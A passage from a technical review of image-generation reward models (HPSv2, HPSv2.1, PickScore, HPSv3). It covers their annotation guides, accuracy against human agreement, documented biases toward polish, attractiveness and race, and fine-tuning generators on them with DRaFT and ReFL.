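The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose cat A has two horns and looks plain, cat B has one horn and looks slightly better, and cat C has no horns and looks slightly better again. A beats B and B beats C, because the cats in each pair look about equally good and the one with more horns wins. But the small differences in looks add up, so C may look clearly better than A, in which case C beats A. An annotator who has to rank all three must break the rule for at least one pair. A single score can't reproduce the circle, since it always puts the images in one order. It is unknown how often this happened, but it would make the labels least consistent on pairs where looks and content conflict.

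### What the labels can teach about the prompt

A model trained on these rankings can learn something about how faithfully an image follows its prompt from pairs that look about equally good, because annotators then have to choose by faithfulness. It learns less about this from pairs in which one image is both better-looking and more faithful, because looks alone would predict the winner. Such pairs are probably common, since a better generator tends to be better at both. When annotators prefer a better-looking image that leaves out part of the prompt, the model learns to score it higher despite the omission.

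The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt and rates only how an image looks, picks the preferred image in 76.8% of HPD v2's test pairs. CLIP-H, which was trained to match images with text, does so in only 65.1%, according to *HPSv3*. On Pick-a-Pic the order was reversed, with CLIP-H at 60.8% and the aesthetic score no better than chance. Part of the difference arises because HPD v2's test set includes some very weak generators, whose images are easy to reject on looks alone.

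HPSv2 keeps some ability to match pictures to prompts, since it starts from CLIP. *FouRA* (2024), a paper on adapting image generators to new styles, used HPSv2.1, the later version, to score a picture of a cat against the prompt "Origami". The score was only 21.6, and it rose as the prompt came closer to what the picture showed. So a picture of the wrong thing still scores badly, but that is a much easier test than counting horns.

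HPSv2 does worse than PickScore on harder tests, and trails it on all eight prompt-match tests that *GenAI-Bench* lists. It gets 4.0% on Winoground against PickScore's 6.8%, and 63.1 on DrawBench against 72.3, though the gap on EditBench is only 0.2 points. The comparison is fairly clean because both models started from CLIP-H and had nearly the same training objective. The annotation rule is an obvious possible cause of the gap, but the prompts, generators and annotators also differed. *GenAI-Bench* suggests that both models may also be limited by training data with too few prompts that combine several objects and attributes.

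The rule affects how to interpret a generator trained on HPSv2. If the generator starts to leave out the horns and draw a lovelier cat, the score may be rewarding the choice the annotators were told to make. The image would be worse by the standard of the person who wrote the prompt, but this would not show that the generator was exploiting an error in HPSv2's imitation of its annotators. Collecting more labels under the same guide would not fix the problem.

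### Training, and what 224 pixels hide

The team fine-tuned ViT-H/14, the same CLIP-H that PickScore uses, for 4,000 steps. As with HPS, they trained only the later layers of the image and text networks. Early layers tend to detect general features such as edges and textures, so freezing them limits how much of CLIP's broad knowledge the training can overwrite. The training objective is nearly the same as PickScore's.

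The image network takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts them into 256 squares of 14 × 14. Many generators now produce images of 1,024 × 1,024, and shrinking one of these to 224 × 224 discards about 95% of its pixels. Each square then covers 64 × 64 pixels of the original. A face in the background of a crowd or a line of small print might fall within a single square.

Two images that differ only in such details get nearly the same score. This does limited harm when comparing generators, because a viewer looking at a small picture would miss many of the same details. It is a bigger problem in training, because fine detail can get worse without lowering the score much. *Reward-Instruct* (2025), which introduces a method for training fast generators on reward models, reports that optimising these low-resolution rewards directly makes it hard to keep fine detail in 1,024-pixel images. To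 counter this, the method adds a separate signal that pushes the generator towards high-resolution output.

### Is it as accurate as a person?

HPSv2 matches the preferences in HPD v2's test set 83.3% of the time. The published test file stores the average of the annotators' rankings, so this figure may measure agreement with that average. If so, HPSv2 is slightly worse than a person, since one annotator agrees with the average 85.0% of the time. The 78.1% agreement between two annotators would then be too low a benchmark, because an average contains less individual noise than any one person's ranking.

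The repository compares several scores on this test set and two others:

| Judge | HPD v2 test set | ImageReward's test set | Ten better generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 84.1% | 66.8% | 74.8% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 62.9% | 67.8% |
| One person | 78.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| HPS | 77.6% | 61.2% | 66.8% |
| Aesthetic score | 76.8% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 65.1% | 67.4% |

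ImageReward's test set has 6,399 comparisons over 466 prompts, with images all made by Stable Diffusion and taken from DiffusionDB. HPSv2 gets 65.7% on this set, which is a better test of how well the score generalises because different annotators followed a different guide. HPSv2 leads ImageReward by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. It leads PickScore by more, perhaps because ImageReward's guide also tended to put image quality first.

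HPSv2 does not keep its lead over PickScore on other test sets. *HPSv3* reports that HPSv2 scores 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset PickScore was trained on, while PickScore scores 70.5%. On the newer HPDv3 test set, the two are nearly level, at 65.3% for HPSv2 and 65.6% for PickScore. HPSv2's 3.5-point lead on HPD v2 is therefore probably due more to its fit to this particular group of annotators and their guide than to a better model of taste in general.

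### Close contests

Annotators agreed least when the two images came from generators of similar quality. Almost everyone rejects the melted faces and smeared backgrounds of a much worse generator, but the choice between two competent ones depends on how the particular images happened to turn out and on personal taste. Under the guide, annotators also have to decide these closer cases by checking the images against the prompt, which takes more careful reading than spotting a deformed hand.

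If a share p of people prefer one image, two people chosen at random will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If people are evenly split between two images, two people chosen at random agree 50% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in score means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring image, so two people agree 61% of the time. A two-point lead raises agreement to 79%, close to the 78.1% measured on HPD v2.

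The last column of the table shows results on a second test set, which the HPSv2 team had annotated in a similar way but with images from ten better generators in place of the weak ones. Agreement between people fell to 65.4%. The aesthetic score fell from 76.8% to 57.8%, so most of its success on the original test must have come from recognising bad generators. HPSv2 fell by ten points, to 73.2%.

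That is still well above 65.4%, but the comparison again makes the model look better than it is if its accuracy is agreement with an average. By the formula, if two people agree on 65.4% of pairs, one person can agree with the majority on at most about 78%. The same calculation for HPD v2 gives a ceiling of 87.5%, and the measured figure was 85.0%. A person would therefore probably match the average on roughly 75% of pairs in the new set, about as often as HPSv2 does.

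Strong generators are therefore hard to rank from a few images, whether people or a model judge them. Averaging over many prompts helps, provided the score's errors are random. *HPSv3* compared several metrics' rankings of 11 generators with a human ranking. HPSv2's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the human one, compared with 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP. But HPSv2 gave three of the strongest generators identical scores, so a high correlation across all the generators doesn't mean a metric can reliably order the best ones.

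Samples from a single generator are even harder to compare. They share a style and typical faults, so the differences between them are small, and HPSv2 was trained on few or no such pairs if its training groups were built as the image counts suggest. ImageReward's test set comes closest to testing this, since its images all come from Stable Diffusion, and there HPSv2 picks the preferred image about two times in three. Training a generator by reinforcement learning relies on these comparisons, because it reinforces whichever of the generator's own samples score higher.

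### Reading the benchmark

The team also published a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts in four styles (animation, concept art, painting and photo). A generator's result is its average HPSv2 score over images made from these prompts. Of the 22 generators in the repository's table, 16 have averages between 26 and 28. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 has the highest, 27.86, and the oldest and weakest models are mostly below 26.

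The ten best generators are only 0.6 points apart. If HPSv2's points work as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the first-place generator would beat the second, which is 0.06 points behind, in 51.5% of comparisons. With the 0.91-point gap between Dreamlike Photoreal and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the higher-scoring generator would still win only 71% of the time. Papers often use bold to mark differences in the second decimal place, but differences that small are almost no help in choosing a generator.

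*HPS v2* warns that scores are comparable only between images made from the same prompt, so a generator tested on other prompts can't be placed in the published table. The researchers also acknowledged that the first HPS drew on Discord users who represented a small portion of the world's people, and that many of its prompts came from experienced users who had tuned them to get the most out of Stable Diffusion. Rewriting the prompts dealt with the tuning, but replacing 2,659 users with 57 annotators can't have made the judges more representative.

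### HPSv2.1

In February 2024 the team released HPSv2.1, which the repository describes only as "trained on higher quality datasets". It is 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate than HPSv2 on the three test sets. The scale changed far more than the accuracy did:

| Generator | HPSv2 | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Refiner 0.9 | 27.80 | 31.34 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 27.86 | 29.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 27.17 | 26.38 |
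| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 26.95 | 25.35 |
| DALL·E 2 | 26.95 | 25.34 |
| GLIDE | 23.55 | 14.51 |

From best to worst, the 22 generators span 4.3 points under HPSv2 and 16.8 under HPSv2.1. The range among the top ten grew from 0.6 points to 4.9. This makes differences easier to see, but the gaps look too wide to treat as Bradley–Terry probabilities. SDXL Refiner's six-point lead over Stable Diffusion 1.4 would mean it wins 99.8% of comparisons, which is hard to believe given how often people disagree.

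The order also changed. Dreamlike Photoreal fell from first to fifth, although it still has the highest score for photos. SDXL Refiner leads Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 7.2 points on animation but by only 2.7 on photos. Three of the benchmark's four styles are art or illustration, so a generator that excels at these can rank first without being the best at photographs.

According to the repository, HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 scores can't be compared directly, but papers often use "HPSv2" for either. Readers can usually tell which version was used from the scores, because an average above 30 is far outside the range of the original benchmark and almost certainly comes from HPSv2.1. Some papers also leave out the multiplication by 100 and report 0.288 instead of 28.8.

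The wider scale also affects training. When a KL penalty keeps the generator close to the base model, the result depends on the score divided by β, so gaps about four times as wide have the same effect as a β about four times smaller. If a developer switches from HPSv2 to HPSv2.1 and keeps the old β, the generator could move much further from the base model, unless the training method rescales the scores first.

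HPSv2.1 was still in regular use in late 2026. In November, *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) trained generators on it, and *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) used it as the main measure of success. The latter paper generated one image per prompt for 1,200 prompts and counted how often the trained generator's image outscored the base model's image from the same starting noise. This win rate follows the rule of comparing scores only within a prompt, and it doesn't depend on the width of the scale. But it counts a lead of 0.01 points as a full win, so a generator that scores very slightly higher than the base model on every prompt would have a win rate of 100%.

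## Tests of what the scores favour: polish, attractive faces and average taste

Accuracy tests measure how often a score's ranking of images differs from people's. For training, a consistent bias in those differences matters more than how often they occur, because a generator can learn the bias. Researchers test for bias by comparing the scores of fixed images that differ mainly in one respect, such as sharpness or the look of a face. Training makes high-scoring images more common, so these tests indicate how it would change the generator's images.

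### Prompts that ask for an ugly image

Some people want a picture that most viewers would call bad, such as a grainy photograph or an ugly caricature. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores reward pictures that fit such requests. Their position paper, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, argues against training generators towards one universal taste.

They started from 300 COCO captions and the labelling guide of VisionReward, a preference model that rates separate aspects of an image, such as clarity, brightness and emotion. The guide describes what a bad image looks like on each aspect. For each caption, the team drew two to four of 12 aspects at random and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad version. A caption about a dog on a beach might become a request for a dim, blurred picture of the same scene.

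Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each score rated both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the degraded picture made from that caption should normally have won. The team used a large vision-language model to determine which picture matched the rewritten caption better, and dropped ties. In a check with 18 people and 40 images, the model agreed with the people 92% of the time, excluding ties.

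| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L (matches images to text) | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L (matches images to text) | 0.913 | 0.954 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.919 | 0.713 |
| HPS | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.854 | 0.709 |
| MPS (a 2024 preference model) | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.711 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.541 | 0.385 |

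Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picked the better match. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's picks of the degraded picture that were right, with recall, the share of pairs with the degraded picture as the right answer in which the model picked it. AUROC is the chance that the model favours the degraded picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is the right answer than in a pair where it is the wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

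CLIP-L's accuracy and F1 together imply that the degraded picture was the correct answer in at least 90% of pairs. Accuracy is therefore close to the share of pairs in which a model preferred the picture the prompt asked for. The AUROC figures are less reliable because they depend on the few pairs in which the undegraded picture was correct.

PickScore chose the requested picture about 85% of the time, while HPSv2.1 did little better than chance. HPSv3 usually preferred the polished picture that ignored the request. Plain CLIP and BLIP did well, so the prompts can't have been too complicated for small models. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on preferences caused the failures.

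That conclusion is better supported for HPSv2.1 than for PickScore. PickScore trails CLIP-L by only six points, and it started from the larger CLIP-H, so the difference in base model could explain some of the gap. HPSv2 also started from CLIP-H, yet HPSv2.1 is 29 points behind PickScore. The preference data are the most likely reason, since HPSv2's annotators had to prioritise looks over fidelity to the prompt. The test may also be too easy, because the degraded picture was generated from the same prompt used for scoring, and a model could sometimes pick it for its content without detecting the blur.

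A second test controls the content better. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces with Google's Nano Banana, then used it to edit each one to look angry, fearful or sad while changing as little else as possible. Given a prompt describing the negative emotion, HPSv2 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 70% of cases for anger, 64% for fear and 88% for sadness. The figures were 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP, but only 19%, 32% and 44% for HPSv3, which usually scored the happy face higher. The team reports no PickScore results for this test.

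They also tested real photographs, because generators often make polished pictures even when asked for bad ones. From AVA, a collection of photographs with labels such as motion blur and image grain, they selected 2,928 in which the flaw seemed intentional. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that described the style and one that left it out. A generator made a clean picture from the plain caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the full caption. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and extreme exposure, and 13.2 for analogue degradation.

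HPSv3 may score generated pictures higher than photographs regardless of blur and grain. Scoring ordinary sharp photographs in the same way would have shown how much of the gap is due to the blur and grain. The team also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86, below most modern generators on HPSv3's leaderboard. That comparison is even weaker because the paintings and the leaderboard images have different prompts. Both tests used only HPSv3, so they are at most indirect evidence about PickScore and HPSv2.

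Two generators that other teams had already trained give a rough check on the fixed-image results. One was a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture was no closer to the request than the one it made from the plain caption, a significantly higher share than for the original Flux. The other was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, which followed the rewritten prompts about as often as its base model did. Its pictures still became more conventional. Those made from the rewritten prompts averaged 10.7 on HPSv3 when scored against the plain captions, compared with 6.5 for the base model. The two runs used different generators and training methods, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the scores alone, but it is what we would expect from the table.

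### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, looked for the trait that most affects a face's score. They took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". An editing model strengthened or weakened each attribute in each photograph by four random amounts, which gave 16,000 faces. They scored every face against the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of each edit.

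| Score | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation with another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes, −0.39 |

"Attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the scores of every preference model except ImageReward. It was not among the top five attributes for plain CLIP or for the aesthetic score. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from a CLIP model, so they probably learned this preference from people's choices.

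Editing a face to look more "attractive" can change other traits too, because the editing model learns the attribute from faces labelled attractive. If those faces tend to be young and wear make-up, the edit will also make a face younger and add make-up. PickScore's scores also rose with "young", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing lipstick", so some of its apparent preference for attractiveness could be a preference for youth or femininity.

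The correlations generally shrank when a language model wrote a detailed caption for each face, but only ImageReward's disappeared.

Editing can also damage an image, and edits towards "unattractive" might do more damage. To rule this out, the team tested unedited photographs, but only with HPSv3, reasoning that the other models had learned only from generated images. HPSv2's dataset does include COCO photographs, so HPSv2 could reasonably have been tested too. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on CelebA-HQ, and also on a second set of faces that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5.

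The team then used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weaker predictors as its penalty rises, to predict HPSv3's scores on CelebA-HQ from all 40 labels. "Attractive" stayed in the model up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attribute stayed only up to 0.25. Attractiveness therefore seems to matter to HPSv3's scores beyond its overlap with youth and make-up.

The effect is much weaker on ordinary generated faces. The team made 10,000 faces with each of five generators, using more varied prompts, and scored each face against its own prompt. Correlations with predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for PickScore and from 0.10 to 0.29 for HPSv2.1. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in scores associated with attractiveness, is at most 6% for PickScore and 8% for HPSv2.1 on these faces, compared with 41% and 46% on the edited ones. A weak bias can still matter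 in training if it is consistent across every prompt that involves a face, because its effect can build up over thousands of optimisation steps.

#### Where the lean comes from

People also tend to favour attractive faces. The team asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The participants also rated how attractive they found each face. The team analysed only how participants ranked the real photographs against each other, since a real face can't contain a generator's mistakes. Even when asked about "image fidelity/quality", participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

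The wording of the annotators' instructions may help explain the differences between the scores. Pick-a-Pic's app told users to click the image they personally preferred, and HPSv2's annotators also considered aesthetic appeal. ImageReward's instructions stressed fidelity and the match to the prompt, and ImageReward has the weakest lean. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and a small study of face rankings can't show that wording is the main cause.

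Mannering and colleagues also used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings. In one simulation, the less attractive real photographs competed against the more attractive generated faces, and the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In the reverse simulation, the more attractive real photographs led by only 12 Elo points, or about 52% of comparisons. The two cases aren't symmetrical, because the average gap in attractiveness ratings was 34 points in the first and 10 in the second.

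The simulations show that attractiveness can outweigh realism when people compare faces. The effect on an overall ranking would be smaller, because most leaderboards also cover landscapes, objects and lettering, but a developer could still gain a few places by making every face more attractive.

#### Asking for an unattractive face

An attractive face is a reasonable guess when the prompt asks only for a face, but not when it asks for "a photo of an unattractive face". The team gave this second prompt to three fast generators and used ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise a score without changing the generator's weights. After 20 steps of optimising for HPSv2.1, the predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of SDXL-Turbo's faces rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The average HPSv2.1 score of PixArt-α's images rose from 28.4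 to 34.8, even though they matched the prompt less well.

As a remedy, the team subtracts the part of the score that depends on attractiveness. A second model predicts how attractive a face is, and the corrected score is

corrected score = score + b0 × attractiveness + b1,

with b0 and b1 fitted so that the corrected score carries little information about attractiveness but stays close to the original. After fitting on 1,000 images per generator, the team tested the correction on another 9,000. PickScore's correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.11, and HPSv2.1's to 0.10 or less. The correction needs its own attractiveness model and deals with only one known bias. A generator trained on the corrected score might still find faces that fool the attractiveness model.

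### Race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* reports a similar test on sets of images that show people of different races and genders in the same pose or job. The images within a set aren't perfectly matched, since earrings, facial hair or backgrounds sometimes differ too. The researchers scored the images against a range of prompts, including occupations and traits such as "dishonest", and used regression to measure how much of the score depended on race and gender.

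On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even for unflattering prompts, so an association between White faces and flattering words doesn't fully explain the result. PickScore's rankings leaned in the same direction, but less strongly.

Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. The scores tended to favour the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, according to US labour statistics. But they favoured men in a fair number of occupations held mostly by women, and never favoured women in those held mostly by men. The gaps were smaller when the image showed a uniform or workplace, which suggests that gender affects the scores partly as a sign of whether the person fits the job.

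In a separate experiment, the researchers used ReNO to optimise images for these scores. They started from noise that produced a person of a known group, kept the prompt neutral ("a photo of a doctor"), and raised the score. The figures below are averages of the rates for Asian, Black and Latino starting images. The "fine detail" control raises only the amount of fine texture and is not learned from data.

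| What the optimiser raised | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Fine detail | 20% |

HPSv2 clearly pushes towards White faces, but there is little sign here that PickScore does, since it changed race about as often as the control. A CLIP-based classifier assigned the races and may misread heavily altered images, but this error would have to be very large to explain the gap of nearly 70 points between HPSv2 and the control.

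Optimising images for a higher PickScore increased the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any score tested. The prompts asked for ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a phone. The likely source is PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, in which researchers found a lot of sexual material.

### When more detail doesn't raise the score

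A glossier picture may not always score higher. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to expand short prompts into richer ones, then generated images from the expanded versions. When they scored these more elaborate images against the original short prompts, the scores often fell.

Their explanation begins with the information in an image. Some of it, I(v;t), is information that the image v shares with the text t. The rest, I(v|t), is everything that the text doesn't mention, such as texture, atmosphere and background objects. They approximate the CLIP score as

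I(v;t) / √(I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t))).

If the information in the text, I(t), is 1, a plain image with 0.8 units of shared information and 0.2 of extra information scores 0.8/√1, or 0.80. A richer image with 0.9 units of each scores 0.9/√1.8, or 0.67, even though it covers more of the prompt. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP computes the angle between two vectors rather than measuring information, but it illustrates a plausible problem with matching a short caption to a crowded picture.

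For PickScore and HPSv2, the measured drop is tiny. The team generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from both the short and the expanded prompts:

| Score | Short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.555 | 6.780 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, PickScore's drop of 0.022 points would lower the chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. CLIP's much larger drop would lower it to about 20% if its scores were on the same scale. Training on preferences seems to have removed most of CLIP's penalty for extra detail without adding a reward for it.

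In another test, the team compared newer images made from expanded prompts with the images that Pick-a-Pic's users had preferred. PickScore scored the newer image higher in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%, while CLIP was close to chance at 53%. The newer images also came from stronger generators, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the generators. The team counted the newer image as the better one in every pair, which is debatable, since someone who asks for a cat may or may not like getting a cat in a candlelit library.

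Ba and colleagues expect scores with this flaw to push strong generators towards sparse, plain images. But their own training run with PickScore added detail and produced the highest aesthetic score of any run, although it also distorted style and colour. PickScore and HPSv2 seem to reward a clean, vivid, attractive look more reliably than extra content. This would make sense for models that shrink every picture to 224 pixels across, because colour and lighting survive the shrinking better than small objects.

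### Whose taste is the average?

PickScore and HPSv2 are meant to predict typical choices, and typical users may well want polish. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their makers claim, but object to the goal of predicting typical choices. A sharp, pleasant image is a sensible default when a prompt doesn't mention style.

People's choices also involve more than polish. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, used a language model to infer general principles from the choices in several datasets. It produced 56 principles for Pick-a-Pic, including 16 on lighting and colour, 14 on prompt and style, and 6 on correct anatomy and structure. It produced 12 for HPSv2's dataset, including 3 on lighting and colour and 3 on prompt and style. The number of principles doesn't show how much each one matters, but users do seem to care about the prompt as well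 as the look.

The defence fails when the prompt asks for blur, anger or an unattractive face. PickScore is supposed to predict which image the person who typed the prompt would pick, and someone who typed "blurred" presumably wanted blur. HPSv2 is also meant to judge images in light of the prompt, so it is also wrong to prefer the sharp image, though this error may come from the annotation guide. Such prompts are probably rare in the test sets, so a model can fail on most of them and still have high accuracy.

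Guo and colleagues add that one generator can serve both groups of users. Nano Banana produced conventional pictures from plain captions and degraded ones when asked, and the difference between the two was much larger than for any other generator they tested.

#### From predicting the majority to serving only the majority

When a prompt leaves the style open, an average score can predict preferences accurately and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose 60% of people prefer a vivid version of a scene and 40% a muted one. An accurate Bradley–Terry model would score the vivid version 0.41 points higher. Suppose also that a generator initially produces the two versions equally often, and a developer trains it on this score with a KL penalty of strength β. In the ideal solution, β = 1 gives vivid images 60% of the time, matching people's preferences, but β = 0.1 gives them 98% of the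 time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 images from the original generator would give a vivid one practically every time. The 40% who prefer muted images would almost never see one.

Pick-a-Pic's user IDs make it possible to measure how far individuals really differ. *Personalize at Test Time* studied 631 people who had each made more than 60 choices. The researchers condensed 512 visual attributes, such as art style, palette and mood, into 50 dimensions, and trained a network to score any image on each. A user's personal score is a weighted sum,

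personal score = w1·d1 + w2·d2 + … + w50·d50,

where the d's are the image's scores on the 50 dimensions and the w's are that user's weights. The weights come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the user's own past choices. To cope with short histories, the method starts from weights shared by everyone and learns how each user departs from them.

On 50 held-out choices per user, personal weights predicted the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by all users. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points whether users had supplied about a dozen training choices or more than 60. So at least part of what looks like noise in an average score is stable personal taste.

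The gain may be somewhat inflated. Winning images recur in Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, so if the researchers split each user's choices at random, the same image could appear in both the training and test data. The personal weights could then partly reflect familiar images. The people studied were also the app's keener users, who may have more settled tastes than someone who tries it once.

The researchers then used the personal scores to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, working from a profile of each user's past choices, chose the personalised image over the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. The users didn't judge the images, so the figure depends on how well GPT-5.5 infers a person's taste from ten earlier pairs. In the same comparisons, PickScore scored the personalised image higher 47.6% of the time and HPS did so 52.0% of the time, so a developer who tracked only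 those two scores would have seen no improvement.

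## DRaFT: following the score's own gradient

Clark, Vicol and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) were the first to optimise an image generator strongly against both scores. Their paper, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which calculates how each trainable weight in the generator affects the score, then changes the weights to raise it. The experiments still show clearly what happens when a generator is trained hard to raise PickScore and HPSv2, although DRaFT is now mostly a baseline for newer methods and the generator it trained, Stable Diffusion 1.4, dates from 2022.

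### From the score back to the weights

PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so a computer can work out how much the score would change if any one pixel changed slightly. Together, these rates of change are the gradient of the score. DRaFT carries the gradient back into the generator in five steps:

1. The generator turns random noise into an image in 50 denoising steps, and the preference model scores the image.
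2. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, finds how each pixel affects the score.
3. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Backpropagation through the decoder finds how each number in the latent affects the score.
4. Backpropagation through the last K denoising steps finds how each trainable weight affects the latent, and therefore the score.
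5. The optimiser moves every trainable weight a little in the direction that raises the score, and the cycle starts again with new prompts and noise.

The weights enter through the network's noise predictions. In the last denoising step,

finished latent = (x1 − σ1 · ε) / α1,

where x1 is the almost finished latent, ε is the noise the network predicts in it, and α1 and σ1 are fixed numbers for that step. A small change to a weight changes ε, which changes the latent, the pixels and finally the score. Multiplying the rates of change along this chain gives the effect of the weight on the score.

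To save memory, DRaFT keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer with weight matrix W then uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, B can be 1,000 × 32 and A 32 × 1,000, so together they hold 64,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

Backpropagating through all 50 steps works badly because the gradients tend to explode. With K = 1, training backpropagates through only the last step. A variant called DRaFT-LV also uses only the last step, but it adds fresh noise to two copies of the finished image, denoises each copy and adds up the gradients. This makes training about twice as efficient for roughly 10% more compute.

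ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, is closely related to DRaFT. It stops denoising at a random step near the end, predicts the clean image in a single step, and backpropagates through that prediction. According to *ImageReFL* (2025), the stopping point is typically within the last 10 steps of a 40-step schedule.

Training through only the last step still affects every step, because the generator uses the same added weights throughout. Clark and colleagues tried switching these weights on only near the end, and found that they had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

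### Why this is faster than trial and error

Reinforcement learning usually treats the score as a black box. It generates images, scores them, and makes the denoising choices that led to higher scores more likely. Each image provides only one number, so it takes many images to find out which changes raise the score. The gradient of HPSv2 gives the rate at which the score changes with each of the three colour values in each of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers per image.

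Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using the aesthetic score and 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. This speedup was measured on one easy task, and later comparisons found smaller gaps.

### Three scores, three styles

The team then trained separate generators on the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2, using the same 45 animal prompts. The three scores produced clearly different styles, even from the same random seeds. HPSv2 generally made the images more colourful and less photographic. A generator trained on HPSv2 with only these prompts also applied its new style to other subjects.

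A larger DRaFT run used the prompts from HPSv2's dataset and trained for 10,000 steps with 16 images per step, which took about eight hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The table gives average HPSv2 scores on the standard benchmark, multiplied by 100.

| Generator | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untrained | 26.95 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best in the original benchmark | 27.86 |
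| DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore | 28.70 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 30.33 |
| DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts | 33.49 |
| ReFL | 34.27 |
| DRaFT through the last step | 34.67 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |

DRaFT-LV scored 7.5 points higher on HPSv2 than the best generator in the original benchmark, a wider gap than the one between that benchmark's best and worst generators. HPSv2 was trained on images with far lower scores, so there is little reason to trust it at scores this high.

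Clark and colleagues also trained a generator on a weighted mix of all three scores. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the model before this training did so less than half the time, so training on these scores can make images match their prompts better. But it sometimes produced richly detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### What transfer can prove

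Two rows of the table show whether the gains carry over to new prompts. Training on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic's prompts achieved 78% of the gain from training on HPSv2's own prompts. The generator had therefore learned a general way to raise the score, but this doesn't show that the images were better, because a tendency to oversaturate every image would carry over to new prompts just as well.

A gain on a score that wasn't used in training is stronger evidence, because it can rule out flaws that only one score has. Training on PickScore raised HPSv2 by 1.75 points, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2. Some of this increase probably reflects tastes shared by the two groups of people whose preferences the scores were trained on. But both scores are fine-tuned versions of CLIP-H, so they probably fail to penalise many of the same faults. Training could exploit a weakness inherited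 from CLIP-H and raise both scores without making the images look any better.

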